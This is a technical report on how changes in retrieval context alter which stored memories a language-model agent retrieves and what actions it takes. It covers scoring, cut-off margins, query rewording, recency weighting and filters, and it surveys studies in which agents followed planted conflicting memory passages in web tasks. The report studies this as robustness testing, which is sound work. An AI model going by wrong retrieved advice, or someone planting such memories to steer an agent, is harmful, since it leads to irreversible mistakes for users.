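# Retrieval-context shift in memory-augmented language-model agents: how it causes errors and how to test for it

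## What a memory-augmented agent retrieves, and what a shift in retrieval context is

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions (sending a message, querying a database, issuing a payment) and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself keeps nothing from one task to the next. Its weights do not change during use, and the prompt it reads before each action has limited room. Developers therefore give many agents a long-term memory, a collection of records stored outside the model that the agent can consult in later tasks. This collection tends to outgrow the prompt, so some component has to select a few records that suit the current situation. If the situation changes, the selection can change too, and an agent with the same records may then act differently, and sometimes wrongly.

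### From record to action

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes the usual workflow in stages. The system first extracts facts, preferences and events from an interaction and saves them as entries. Later it merges similar entries, updates old ones and drops those of little use. Google's *Memory*, a guide for people who build agents, distinguishes this long-term archive from the session, which is the history of a single conversation. In the guide's example, a user mentions in one conversation that Project Alpha is a favourite project. The program adds the finished conversation to the archive, and in a new conversation a second agent searches the archive to answer a question about the project. The rest of this report calls the archive the memory store. The current conversation is not part of the store, but it often influences the search.

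The retriever is the component that selects records, and the retrieved set is the records that reach the prompt at a given step. Many retrievers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. According to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*, Google's hosted memory service, Memory Bank, compares the embedding of a search query with the embeddings of the stored facts and returns the nearest facts first. It returns three facts unless the developer sets another number. The developer also chooses the query, and Google Cloud suggests the user's last message as one option. Amazon's counterpart, documented in AWS's *RetrieveMemoryRecords*, takes a query, filters and a limit, and returns records in order of relevance.

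In some designs, the model itself selects which memories to retrieve, and the situation influences its choice. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model Claude sees a list of memory files and chooses which ones to open. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The directory holds one file of service guidelines and one of refund policies, and Claude opens only the guidelines. This is not an error, since the user has not yet supplied the ticket, but the contents of the refund file cannot affect the reply until Claude opens it.

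The model reads the retrieved set in its prompt, along with the task and the recent conversation, and produces an action. The agent may then write new records, so the next step can start from a slightly different store.

### Notation, and the two routes from context to action

Call the memory store *M*. Call the retrieval context *c*: everything apart from the store that the retriever's choice depends on. The retrieved set *R* and the action *a* then come about in two steps:

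*R* = *f*(*M*, *c*)

*a* ~ π(*a* | *c*, *R*)

Here *f* is the retriever and π is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible action given its prompt. "~" means the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. If a language model writes the search query or picks the files, *R* can also vary between runs.

Surveys of the field give nearly the same formulation in different notation. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the retriever takes the store, the agent's current observation and the task as inputs, and the model then acts on the observation, the task and whatever the retriever returned. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the whole repository from the part that the agent retrieves at one moment. This distinction matters because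 memory of this kind affects behaviour through the retrieval term, not through changes to the model's weights, as the formal definition in *ByteRover* (2026) shows. A record that *f* leaves out of *R* cannot influence the action at that step, however important it is, unless the same information also appears in *c*.

The symbol *c* appears in both equations, so a change in context can affect the action in two ways. It can change which records the retriever selects, and those records can change the action. This is the retrieval-mediated effect. The model can also respond to the new messages themselves, which is the direct effect. An angry message from a customer may do both by altering the search and making the model more likely to placate the customer regardless of what the search returns. Comparing the two final actions does not show which effect was responsible.

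Some parts of the context can affect the action through only one route. A limit on the number of records acts on the retriever and normally never appears in the prompt, so it can affect the action only through *R*. The available routes also depend on when the system retrieves. Hu and colleagues note that some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve repeatedly as the task goes on. If a system retrieves only at the start, a message that arrives halfway through cannot change the retrieved set, so it can affect the action only through the direct route.

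### A refund agent

An invented case makes this concrete. A company runs an agent that handles refunds. Its memory store contains three notes:

- Note 1: Pay refunds under $200 for late parcels at once.
- Note 2: Hold all refunds on account 88 until its fraud review closes.
- Note 3: Apologise for late parcels and offer free shipping.

The retriever may place two notes in the prompt. The task is to refund $120 on account 88, and the fraud review is still open. The recent messages concern a late parcel in context A and a login reset in context B. These messages don't affect whether the refund should be held, so the right action in both contexts is to hold it.

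The agent holds the payment in context B, where note 2 is in its prompt, and pays in context A, where note 2 is missing. The notes and the model are the same in both runs. Paying is reasonable given the prompt in A, which includes a rule in favour of paying quickly and doesn't mention the hold.

### What counts as a shift

A retrieval-context shift is a change in *c* while the store and the model stay the same. Two versions of one test case that differ only in *c*, like A and B above, form a context pair. An action flip occurs when the agent acts differently in the two versions. "Retrieval-context shift" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and researchers have studied the problem from several angles under different names. *MemFail* (2026) has an error class called "retrieval failures", which covers any case where the needed record is not retrieved, whether or not a change of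 context caused it. The 2026 conference paper *Operative Contexts* introduces "silent contextual misalignment" for an agent that acts on the wrong selection of information while the user cannot see the mismatch. This term is broader in a different way, because it also covers outdated and conflicting information.

Several parts of the context can shift, and the refund agent could meet any of them:

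| What shifts | How the retrieved set can change |
|---|---|
| Query wording | "Refund account 88" and "compensate the customer for the delay" may lie closest to different notes. |
| Recent messages | If the agent builds its query from the conversation, talk of a late parcel favours notes about late parcels. |
| Task state | A search during the drafting of an apology may favour other notes than a search just before payment. |
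| Time | A filter on the date of the last update can exclude an old hold that is still in force. |
| Filters | A search restricted to shipping notes never considers a note filed under fraud. |
| Number of records allowed | With room for three notes, all three would reach the prompt. |

Most of these are ordinary settings in commercial services. According to Google Cloud, Memory Bank considers only records whose scope, such as a user ID, exactly matches the scope in the request, and developers can filter further by topic, custom label or date. The AWS service searches by the beginning of a namespace, which works much like a folder path. Task state is less visible as a setting but probably just as important. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record can be relevant to a task but useless for a particular decision, since planning may require a general procedure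 and a tool call may require exact parameters.

If developers give Memory Bank no similarity query, as in the last row of the table, it returns every record in the scope. The wording of the request and the drift of the conversation then cannot change *R*, and only a change of scope or filter can. The problem therefore arises only when the retriever has to leave some records out. Even then, a shift may be harmless, because the retriever may return the same records in both contexts or different records that lead to the same action.

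Three other things can look like a shift in retrieval context when only the agent's behavior is visible. If someone adds, edits or deletes a note between the two runs, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the context. If the operator switches to another model, the agent may act differently on identical records. If note 2 reaches the prompt but the agent pays anyway, retrieval has worked but uptake, the influence of a retrieved memory on what the agent does, has failed.

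The first of these is easy to miss when the needed record itself hasn't changed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls it "functional forgetting" when an old memory remains in the store but becomes inaccessible as its retrieval rank falls. New records competing for the same few places can cause this even if the query stays the same. The needed record is then intact but missing from the prompt, as in context A, though the cause is a change in *M* rather than in *c*.

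Errors can be just as deceptive when a model has the right information but fails to use it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete histories in which a value changed several times and asked for the current one. Models often answered with an old value. Better retrieval would not fix this, because the current value was already in the prompt.

### When a changed action is an error

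An agent should act differently when circumstances differ, so an action flip is not in itself a mistake. Let *a*\*(*c*) be the right action in context *c*. An action flip is an error only if *a*\*(*c*) stayed the same or changed to an action other than the one the agent took.

In the refund case, *a*\* is "hold" in both contexts, so the flip to "pay" in A is an error. If one context instead contained a message from the fraud team saying that the review had closed, paying would be right in that context and holding in the other, so an agent that flipped accordingly would be correct. If the customer's latest message instead withdrew the request, the right action would change from holding the refund to closing the request. An agent that switched from holding to paying would then be right to change its action but would choose the wrong one. An agent can also be wrong without flipping, for example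 if it keeps holding after the review has closed. An evaluator comparing two contexts therefore has to determine the right action for each one separately before looking at what the agent did.

### What the store holds and what a search can reach

The error in context A depends on the difference between what the store contains and what the agent can retrieve from it in a given context. *MemFail* gives an example. The original information was that a woman named Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write one from a coastal resort far from where she grew up. The store held enough to recover the hometown condition, but the retrieved records mentioned only "certain visits to places" and a collection of postcards. The model answered "maybe", but the right answer was no. As with note 2, the agent retrieved the general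 habit but not the condition that decided the answer.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, measured the gap on a larger scale. They created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden characteristics each, such as skills, past events or a liking for blunt feedback, and had agents with different memory systems help these users with a series of tasks. Afterwards a language model tried to reconstruct each characteristic from the agent's memory, once with the whole store in view and once with only the five records that the system's own search returned. A second model graded the reconstructions from 0 to 1. For the three memory systems where the comparison is fair, the average score was 0.61 to 0.62 from the whole store and 0.47 to 0.54 through the search. (A fourth system wrote so much that its full store did not fit into the reader's prompt.)

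In the system that stored raw conversation, scores for the way users like to be helped fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, while scores for one-off past events fell from 0.45 to 0.30. A hold on one account until a specific review closes looks more like a one-off event, but this is a guess because Ma and colleagues studied facts about users, not business rules.

How a system writes its records seems to contribute to the gap. In *Memory Tax* (2026), systems that condensed the history into memory entries found the complete evidence in the first round of search for fewer questions than a plain search over the raw text did. The evidence was often still stored, but it was scattered over several entries, mixed with unrelated material or reworded. These measurements show that a system can store information and still fail to retrieve it. They are weaker evidence about shifts, because Ma and colleagues used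 one fixed query for each characteristic and did not vary the context around it.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew the same distinction for human memory in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, and they did vary the cue. They read lists of words grouped by category to 929 high-school students. At recall, half saw the category names and half did not. Both halves had learned the words under the same conditions, so what they had stored should have been the same on average. On the 48-word list with one word per category, the cues raised recall from about 16 words to about 35. They called the stored words available and the words a person could produce under given conditions accessible, and concluded that one cannot infer what is available from what is accessible.

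## How a changed context changes which memories are retrieved

For a software agent, the cue is usually the search query. Most retrievers score every candidate record by how well it fits the query, then return the records with the highest scores. A change of context can therefore alter the retrieved set by changing the scores, excluding some records from consideration, or changing how many records are returned.

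### Scoring, filtering and the cut-off

A retriever that uses embeddings works roughly like this:

1. It turns the query into an embedding, or vector. The system has normally embedded every stored record beforehand.
2. It scores each record by comparing the record's vector with the query's.
3. It applies any filters. Some systems filter before they score, so that they never compare the excluded records at all.
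4. It sorts the remaining records and keeps the top *k*, where *k* is the number of records allowed.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, give the two usual ways of scoring as the dot product and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

*s*(*r*, *c*) = (*q*<sub>*c*</sub> · *v*<sub>*r*</sub>) / (|*q*<sub>*c*</sub>| |*v*<sub>*r*</sub>|)

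Here *v*<sub>*r*</sub> is the vector of record *r*, and *q*<sub>*c*</sub> is the vector of the query that the system forms in context *c*. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The record's vector doesn't depend on the context, so a new context affects this score only by changing the query vector, which changes the scores of all the records.

Older keyword retrievers split the query into words ("tokenise" it) and score each record by the words it shares with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. Such a retriever easily finds the note about account 88 if the query contains "88", but has few words to match if the query only mentions "the customer's money".

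Suppose the refund agent's retriever forms its query from the task and the recent messages, and returns two notes. The scores below are invented:

| Note | Score in A (late parcel) | Score in B (login reset) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Pay refunds for late parcels at once | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 2: Hold refunds on account 88 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 3: Apologise and offer free shipping | 0.74 | 0.58 |

In context A, the agent retrieves notes 1 and 3, and note 2 misses by 0.04. In context B, it retrieves notes 2 and 1. Nothing in the prompt in A shows the model that a third note came close. A score of 0.70 isn't bad in itself, since a note with that score would have ranked second to note 1 in B if note 2 had been absent.

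### Margins

What matters is the distance to the cut-off. Let *t*<sub>*k*</sub>(*r*, *c*) be the *k*-th highest score among the records other than *r*, and define the margin of *r* as

*m*(*r*, *c*) = *s*(*r*, *c*) − *t*<sub>*k*</sub>(*r*, *c*)

Ties aside, the retriever returns *r* if *r*'s margin is positive and omits it if the margin is negative. A change of context therefore adds or removes a record when it changes the sign of the record's margin. Note 2's margin is 0.70 − 0.74 = −0.04 in A and 0.79 − 0.58 = 0.21 in B, so the retriever returns it in B but not in A.

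A record can drop out of the prompt even if its own score stays the same. Between A and B, note 2 gains 0.09 and note 3 loses 0.16, and either change alone would have brought note 2 into the prompt. An evaluator who tracks only the needed record's score can therefore miss why it dropped out.

When a record's margin is small, a small change in scores can move it into or out of the retrieved set. If a change of context moves no score by more than δ, it moves no margin by more than 2δ, because the record's score can fall by δ while the cut-off rises by δ. A record whose margin is larger than 2δ in either direction therefore cannot enter or leave the retrieved set. In context A, score changes of just over 0.02 in the right directions would be enough to bring note 2 into the set, while in context B it would take changes of more than 0.105 to push it out. These numbers are meaningful only within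 one retriever, since a gap of 0.04 may be large for one embedding model and trivial for another.

### Query wording

Two wordings of the same request get different vectors. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection and adds the results to the prompt a language model uses to answer a question.

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) used questions from four standard question sets. For each set and each style, they had a language model rewrite 5,000 questions to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also added typos, and translated questions into Afrikaans and back. In a manual check of 250 questions, about 95% of the rewrites kept the original answer.

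Two retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, then searched using the altered questions. Recall@5, which measures how much of the needed material is among the top five results, fell by an average of 16.7% with Contriever and 13.3% with ModernBERT, relative to the original questions. Round-trip translation lowered recall by 19.56% on average, typos by 18.51%, and changes in politeness by 6.48%. The largest drop was 40.41%, for Contriever on informal versions of real web searches. Across nine language models, answer quality fell by an average of 24.38% with Contriever and 19.52% with ModernBERT.

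Rewording can also affect the answer directly, so Cao and colleagues ran the models without retrieval as well. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, rewording lowered answer performance by 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. Informal wording hardly affected the models without retrieval, so its effect on the models with retrieval probably comes from the retriever.

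The difference between 22.53 and 10.78 isn't a sound estimate of the effect of retrieval, because a model that answers from its own knowledge may react to a typo differently from a model that has the relevant passage in its prompt. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. Typos seriously hurt performance when models had no documents, but models that received the correct documents mostly recovered, especially when the typos affected only 10% of the words.

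Perçin and colleagues also measured the retrievers separately. They made five altered versions of each question for each kind of change. These are the Recall@5 results, in percent, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, for the embedding retriever BGE and for BM25:

| Version of the question | BGE | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.59 | 35.87 |
| More formal | 61.65 | 32.80 |
| Redundant detail added | 55.10 | 23.64 |
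| Made ambiguous | 51.60 | 23.55 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 50.04 | 25.87 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.35 | 17.12 |

The ambiguity row needs some care because one of the rewrites changed a question about when the Cannes film festival takes place into one about when it "might" be held, which arguably asks for something slightly different. On this question set, answer quality rose and fell with retrieval quality. On biomedical questions, ambiguous and redundant wording hurt the answers considerably even where the embedding retrievers lost little, so the wording probably affected those answers more directly than through retrieval.

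Newer retrievers built on large language models handle misspellings better, but synonyms and paraphrases still lower their scores. Li and colleagues compared eight retrievers on nDCG@10, a measure that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. One misspelled word per query lowered Contriever's score by about 42% on MS MARCO, a set of short web queries, but lowered the scores of three recent general-purpose retrievers by only 6–12%. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered all the retrievers' scores by 22–27%, and paraphrasing lowered them by 13–20%. Some of the synonym drop may have occurred because the replacements damaged the query's meaning, since an automatic method chose them and one published example is the garbled "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

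Query length also seems to matter. Paraphrasing reduced retrieval performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, compared with 6.0 words on MS MARCO. When one word in a long query changes, the retriever can still match the others. If the same holds for agents, short queries like "refund 88" are more vulnerable to rewording.

These experiments all tested document question answering, not agents that act on their own memories. The scoring works the same way in both, so there is good reason to expect the same kind of sensitivity in agents, but the percentages don't apply to them. The document collections held millions of passages, so many could have similar scores, whereas an agent's store may hold a few hundred records. An average drop in recall can also understate how often the retrieved set changes, because some rewrites bring in a needed passage while others push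 one out.

### Recent messages and queries that the agent writes

Many agents search memory with more than the user's latest request. In *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), the coding agent's query combines the description of the software issue with the latest text about the agent's state, and the two share a limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The issue stays the same, but the agent's state changes at every step, so the query can become less similar to a record the agent still needs.

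A simplified calculation shows how conversation can crowd out the task. Assume that a joined query's score is a weighted average of the score for the task text and the score for the recent messages, with weight *w* on the messages. Real embedding models don't average so neatly. Let note 2 score 0.80 against the refund task and 0.60 against the talk of a late parcel, and let note 3 score 0.58 and 0.90. With equal weights, note 2 gets 0.70 and note 3 gets 0.74, as in context A. The two notes tie when

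0.80 − 0.20*w* = 0.58 + 0.32*w*

which gives *w* ≈ 0.42. Below that weight the hold reaches the prompt, and above it the offer of free shipping takes its place. The customer could push the agent over this threshold simply by writing a few more sentences about the parcel.

The redundancy row in the table above is the closest measurement of this. With extra detail, BM25 lost about 34% of its recall and BGE lost about 15%. That detail was related to the question, so unrelated conversation could reduce recall more, but the experiment did not test this.

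Some agents decide whether to search and what to search for. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people write two new versions of each of 600 questions. With one 32-billion-parameter model, these rewrites reversed the decision whether to search in up to 55% of cases, though part of that may be ordinary variation between runs. An agent that skips the search retrieves nothing, regardless of what the store holds.

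When the model does search, small differences can build up. In one example, it had to find which of two films had the director who was born earlier. Its first two searches were almost identical for the original question and a human rewrite. By the fourth search, the model given the rewrite was looking for a "korean movie director", and its last two searches had missed the documents it needed. Across the questions, searches that differed more from the original ones missed needed documents more often. The correlation between similarity and failure was modest (−0.35), and a hard question could cause both the differences and the misses.

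These tests also used document questions, but the mechanism applies to any agent that writes its own queries. It complicates testing because the model interprets the new context before anything reaches the retriever, and that interpretation helps determine the query.

### Elapsed time

Whether time matters depends on the scoring rule. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares several memory designs, including one that ranks purely by similarity and ignores time and another that mixes in recency. The second design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which used language models to simulate the inhabitants of a small town. The models in that simulation are long out of date, but according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use its scoring scheme:

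score = α<sub>recency</sub> · recency + α<sub>importance</sub> · importance + α<sub>relevance</sub> · relevance

Recency is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, where *h* is the number of hours in the simulated world since the agent last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the agent stores the record. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record's embedding and the query's. The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the records, then adds the three scores, each with a weight of 1. It puts the top-ranked records that fit into the prompt.

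Suppose the refund agent scores its notes this way, and the model rated notes 1, 2 and 3 at 5, 8 and 2 for importance. The agent ran the query from context A on both Monday and Friday. At the time of Monday's query, it had last used note 2 two hours earlier and the other notes 100 hours earlier. By Friday's query, searches restricted to shipping notes had returned notes 1 and 3, most recently two hours earlier, and the agent had not used note 2 since Monday.

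| Note | Relevance | Importance | Recency, Monday | Total, Monday | Recency, Friday | Total, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

On Monday the agent retrieves notes 2 and 1, so it sees the hold. On Friday it makes the same query but retrieves notes 1 and 3. Note 2 has dropped out because the agent has not used it recently, so the agent misses the hold even though it is still in force.

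Waiting alone would not have had this effect. If *t* more hours pass and the agent retrieves nothing, the recency of every record shrinks by the same factor, 0.995<sup>*t*</sup>, which the rescaling cancels. The ranking changes only when the agent uses some records and not others (or adds new ones). The system stores the time of last use as part of each record, so resetting it strictly changes *M* rather than *c*. An evaluator who runs two contexts one after the other can overlook that the first search may have altered the results of the second.

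In a design that adds recency without rescaling it, time alone can reorder the records. Suppose the score is relevance plus 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, and the agent has used note 2 just now and note 3 ten hours ago. With the relevance scores from context A, note 2 leads by 1.700 to 1.691. After 100 hours without any retrieval, note 3 leads by 1.316 to 1.306, because the gap between the two recency values has shrunk below note 3's lead in relevance.

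The weights affect retrieval just as much. *Measure Before You Manage* weights recency at 0.5, relevance at 3 and importance at 2, and measures recency in agent steps instead of hours. With those weights, note 2 would still outscore note 3 on Friday, 2.0 to 1.5.

### Filters and the number of records

A filter removes a record regardless of its score, so better wording cannot bring the record back. A filter that is too loose can admit records that it should exclude. If two client companies each have an account 88, the hold for one could reach the prompt during a refund for the other.

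In *When Does Overlap Help?*, Chen and Sun (2026) describe a related problem in a system that retrieves steps from an agent's past work. The system groups steps that mention the same names or numbers or use the same tool. When Chen and Sun combined histories from several sources, labels from one source contaminated those of another. They fixed this by adding the source's name to the front of each label.

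A filter can also change the scores of the records it keeps if the system rescales scores over the current candidates, as the coding agent above does. In the Friday example, a filter that excludes note 1 widens note 3's lead over note 2 from 0.33 to 1.00.

The effect of *k* is simpler, at least in an ordinary ranking. Raising it from 2 to 3 keeps the first two records and adds the third, which in context A would be the hold. Many near misses in the document studies could also be recovered by raising *k*. Cao and colleagues found that typos reduced Contriever's recall by 22.2% when it returned 5 passages but by 12.0% when it returned 100, so many of the passages lost from the top 5 were still in the top 100. The remaining loss shows that some had fallen below the top 100. A larger *k* also brings in more irrelevant records, as Perçin and colleagues point out.

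Some systems limit the total length of the retrieved records instead of their number. A long record can then take the space of two short ones, and if the conversation shares that space, a longer conversation leaves less for memories. The limit can also change the ranking. Chen and Sun's retriever favours records that differ from those already chosen, but only when the limit is at least 192 tokens. A larger limit may therefore leave out records that a smaller one would have returned.

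### Needed records that resemble nothing in the query

Note 2 narrowly missed the cut-off, but a record can be essential to a request and still score far below it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on such cases in *Keep It InMind*. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons usually contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages share no topic and are connected only by knowledge about baking. The language model has that knowledge, but the retriever chooses the records before the model sees them.

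They built 125 tasks of this kind. For each one, they inserted the personal fact into a long conversation history and added 38 more sessions after it. They then asked the same system a direct question about the fact and an indirect question that depended on the fact without mentioning it. Six memory systems, each tested with a small and a large embedding model, answered 76–100% of the direct questions correctly. For the indirect questions, the systems included the fact in the prompt in only 0.8–12% of cases.

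The direct questions show that the systems had stored the facts. The language model could also use them, since it handled 84% of the indirect questions properly when the fact was in its prompt. When it relied on the memory systems to retrieve the fact, it handled at most 14.4%. Every system retrieved the fact more often with the larger embedding model, but never in more than 12% of cases. One system could search up to 15 times per question and still found the fact in only 5.6% or 11.2% of cases, depending on the embedding model. To find the allergy, it would have had to connect the question to nuts before searching for a nut allergy.

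A further check replaced retrieval with a regularly updated profile of at most 200 lines, which was included in every prompt. The model then handled 68.8% of the indirect questions. The profile also differed from the memory systems in other ways, such as how it condensed the conversations, but the gap in performance is large enough that the search step is the most likely cause.

The researchers deliberately built the benchmark from hard cases, discarding 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact looked too much like the query. These figures therefore don't estimate how often agents miss needed memories in ordinary use. The direct and indirect questions also ask for different things, so they don't form a context pair. Still, the figures show that an agent's success on a direct question is poor evidence that it will retrieve the same record when a task depends on it.

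A relevant record that just misses being retrieved needs a different check from one that ranks far down the list. In *SEA-Eval*, a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose, but did not run, a test that tracks a record's rank. The tester takes a task and a stored record known to be relevant to it, then rewords the task without changing what it requires. If small rewordings change the record's rank a lot, the retriever is responding to the wording of the request.

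For the refund agent, an evaluator would reword the request several times and record where the hold ranks each time. This test suits fragile cases like this one, but it could miss the allergy, whose rank might stay very low under every natural wording of the macaron request. The evaluator therefore needs to check both the rank and how much it changes. Recording the scores also helps, because a note in third place may have missed retrieval by 0.04 or by 0.40. These checks require access to the retriever's ranked list, which outside evaluators may not have, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

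## How different retrieved memories lead to different actions

A note's rank affects the action only if the agent acts on what reaches its prompt. The action comes from π(*a* | *c*, *R*), so the clearest test of the retrieved records' effect is to keep the model and the context *c* fixed, change the records *R*, and see whether the action changes. Several teams did this in 2026. Earlier evidence came mostly from observing agents as their memory stores grew.

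### Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and retrieves four examples per task. The second plans short paths for a self-driving car and retrieves one example. The third classifies network traffic by type of attack and retrieves three.

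For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the current task was to the task in the retrieved record (input similarity) and how similar the agent's output was to the solution in that record (output similarity). For the code-writing agent, they measured output similarity with a plagiarism detector. As the memory stores grew, the agents found closer matches and their outputs became more similar to the retrieved solutions, a pattern the researchers call "experience-following".

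Copying a retrieved solution helps if the solution is right, but an agent can copy a wrong one, store its own wrong result and retrieve that later. The researchers call this "error propagation". The health-records agent answered 38.9% of questions correctly when it stored only solutions that matched the known answer, and 13.0% when it stored every solution. With a fixed store of 100 examples it answered 16.9% correctly, so storing every solution was worse than storing nothing new.

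A retrieved record can also resemble the task without containing a solution that fits it. When the researchers deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results, the health-records agent improved from 38.9% to 42.7% and the traffic classifier from 63.3% to 67.7%. Xiong and colleagues (2026) stress in the revised abstract of the conference version that even a seemingly correct solution can mislead an agent that later uses it as an example.

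The link between the two similarities is only a correlation. Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so an agent without memory would produce some of the same pattern. The researchers also plotted running averages, and two averages that both rise as the store grows will correlate whatever makes them rise.

In a check closer to an experiment, the researchers kept the examples retrieved for each of the driving agent's tasks but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, which suggests it had been picking up errors from its records. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. Checks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends, but all three models date from 2024.

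### Changing only the memory

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents prepared memory passages instead of using a retriever. They varied whether the agents saw a passage only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step on. Helpful passages contained good advice for the task, conflicting passages contained plausible but wrong advice, and irrelevant passages, which served as a control, contained good advice for a different task on the same website.

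In one task, the agent had to post a product review. The helpful passage advised going to the product's page, and the conflicting one to the "My Reviews" section of the account. Helpful passages averaged 619 characters and conflicting ones 622. The models always chose the most likely next token, so two runs of the same task should differ only because of the memory.

The first experiments used WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. From 684 tasks, the researchers kept 77 whose outcome had changed when either of two Qwen models saw a helpful or a conflicting passage at the first step. They acknowledge that this inflates the effects, because it selects tasks on which memory makes a difference.

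A language model then judged whether each agent's first action followed the wrong advice. Across five models, the agents complied on roughly 65% of tasks. Let *C* be the set of tasks on which an agent complied, and let *y* be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The loss after compliance is

loss = (1/|*C*|) Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *C*</sub> (*y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>no memory</sup> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>conflicting</sup>)

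This compares each task with itself, so it doesn't matter whether agents comply more often on hard tasks. These are the results when the conflicting passage was visible at every step:

| Model | Complied | Success on those tasks without memory | Success with conflicting memory | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
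| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

All the models complied at similar rates and ended up with low success, so success fell most for the models that did best without memory. This is the "compliance trap" of the title. The intervals exclude zero only for the last two models. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the two models used to select the tasks, which may have enlarged its loss, but Gemini-3-Flash was not used for selection and still lost 18.5 points.

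To avoid selecting tasks by their outcomes, Chen, Bai and Yuille built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks that each contain a correct path and a tempting wrong one. They fixed all the passages before testing any model. One task is a refund to a particular destination. The agent should choose the destination from a menu first, but the conflicting passage advises clicking a prominent orange "Refund" button because the system will supposedly route the money automatically. The table gives the percentage of all 231 tasks that each model completed:

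| Model | No memory | Irrelevant memory | Conflicting memory | Helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 23.8 | 1.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9 | 31.2 | 6.9 | 62.3 |

The irrelevant passages changed success by less than three points, so the extra text alone does not explain the damage. Chance variation between runs does not explain it either, since only 2–3% of failed tasks succeeded when the three open models retried them without memory. The task, website and model stayed the same, so the content of the memory caused the difference.

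In roughly half of the runs with conflicting memory, the three open models later returned to actions like those they took without memory, but often only after doing something irreversible, such as submitting the wrong form. Repeated exposure to wrong advice also did more harm to some models. On the WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's performance dropped about 2.4 times as much when the wrong advice appeared at every step as when it appeared only at the first. A misleading record could therefore do more damage in an agent that retrieves it repeatedly than in one that retrieves only at the start.

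These experiments supplied the memory directly, so they show that *R* can change *a*, but not how often a change in *c* would put such a record in the prompt.

### When the agent acts on a record and when it doesn't

About a third of the first actions on WebArena did not follow the conflicting advice. Averaged over four models, agents adopted the advice 86% of the time on tasks where the model's run without memory showed no strong preference for a strategy, and 43% of the time on tasks where it did show one. The size of this drop varied widely between models. The rate fell from 78% to 10% for Gemma-4-26B, but only from 91% to 75% for Qwen3.5-27B.

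For conflicting advice to cause an error, the agent also has to be able to carry it out. In a follow-up test on 32 MemTrapBench tasks, the researchers replaced the names of buttons and menus in the conflicting passages with names that did not appear on the page. Qwen3.5-27B completed 12.5% of the tasks with the original passages and 40.6% with the altered ones.

The other records in the prompt also affected task completion. When three wrong passages from similar tasks accompanied the original one, the same model completed 31.2% of the tasks, probably because it had to work out which passage applied. With both changes, it completed 62.5%, close to the 65.6% it completed without memory. For Gemma-4-26B, the extra passages made no clear difference. A record's influence can therefore depend on the rest of the retrieved set, so an evaluator who tests each record alone may misjudge its effect when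 it is retrieved with others.

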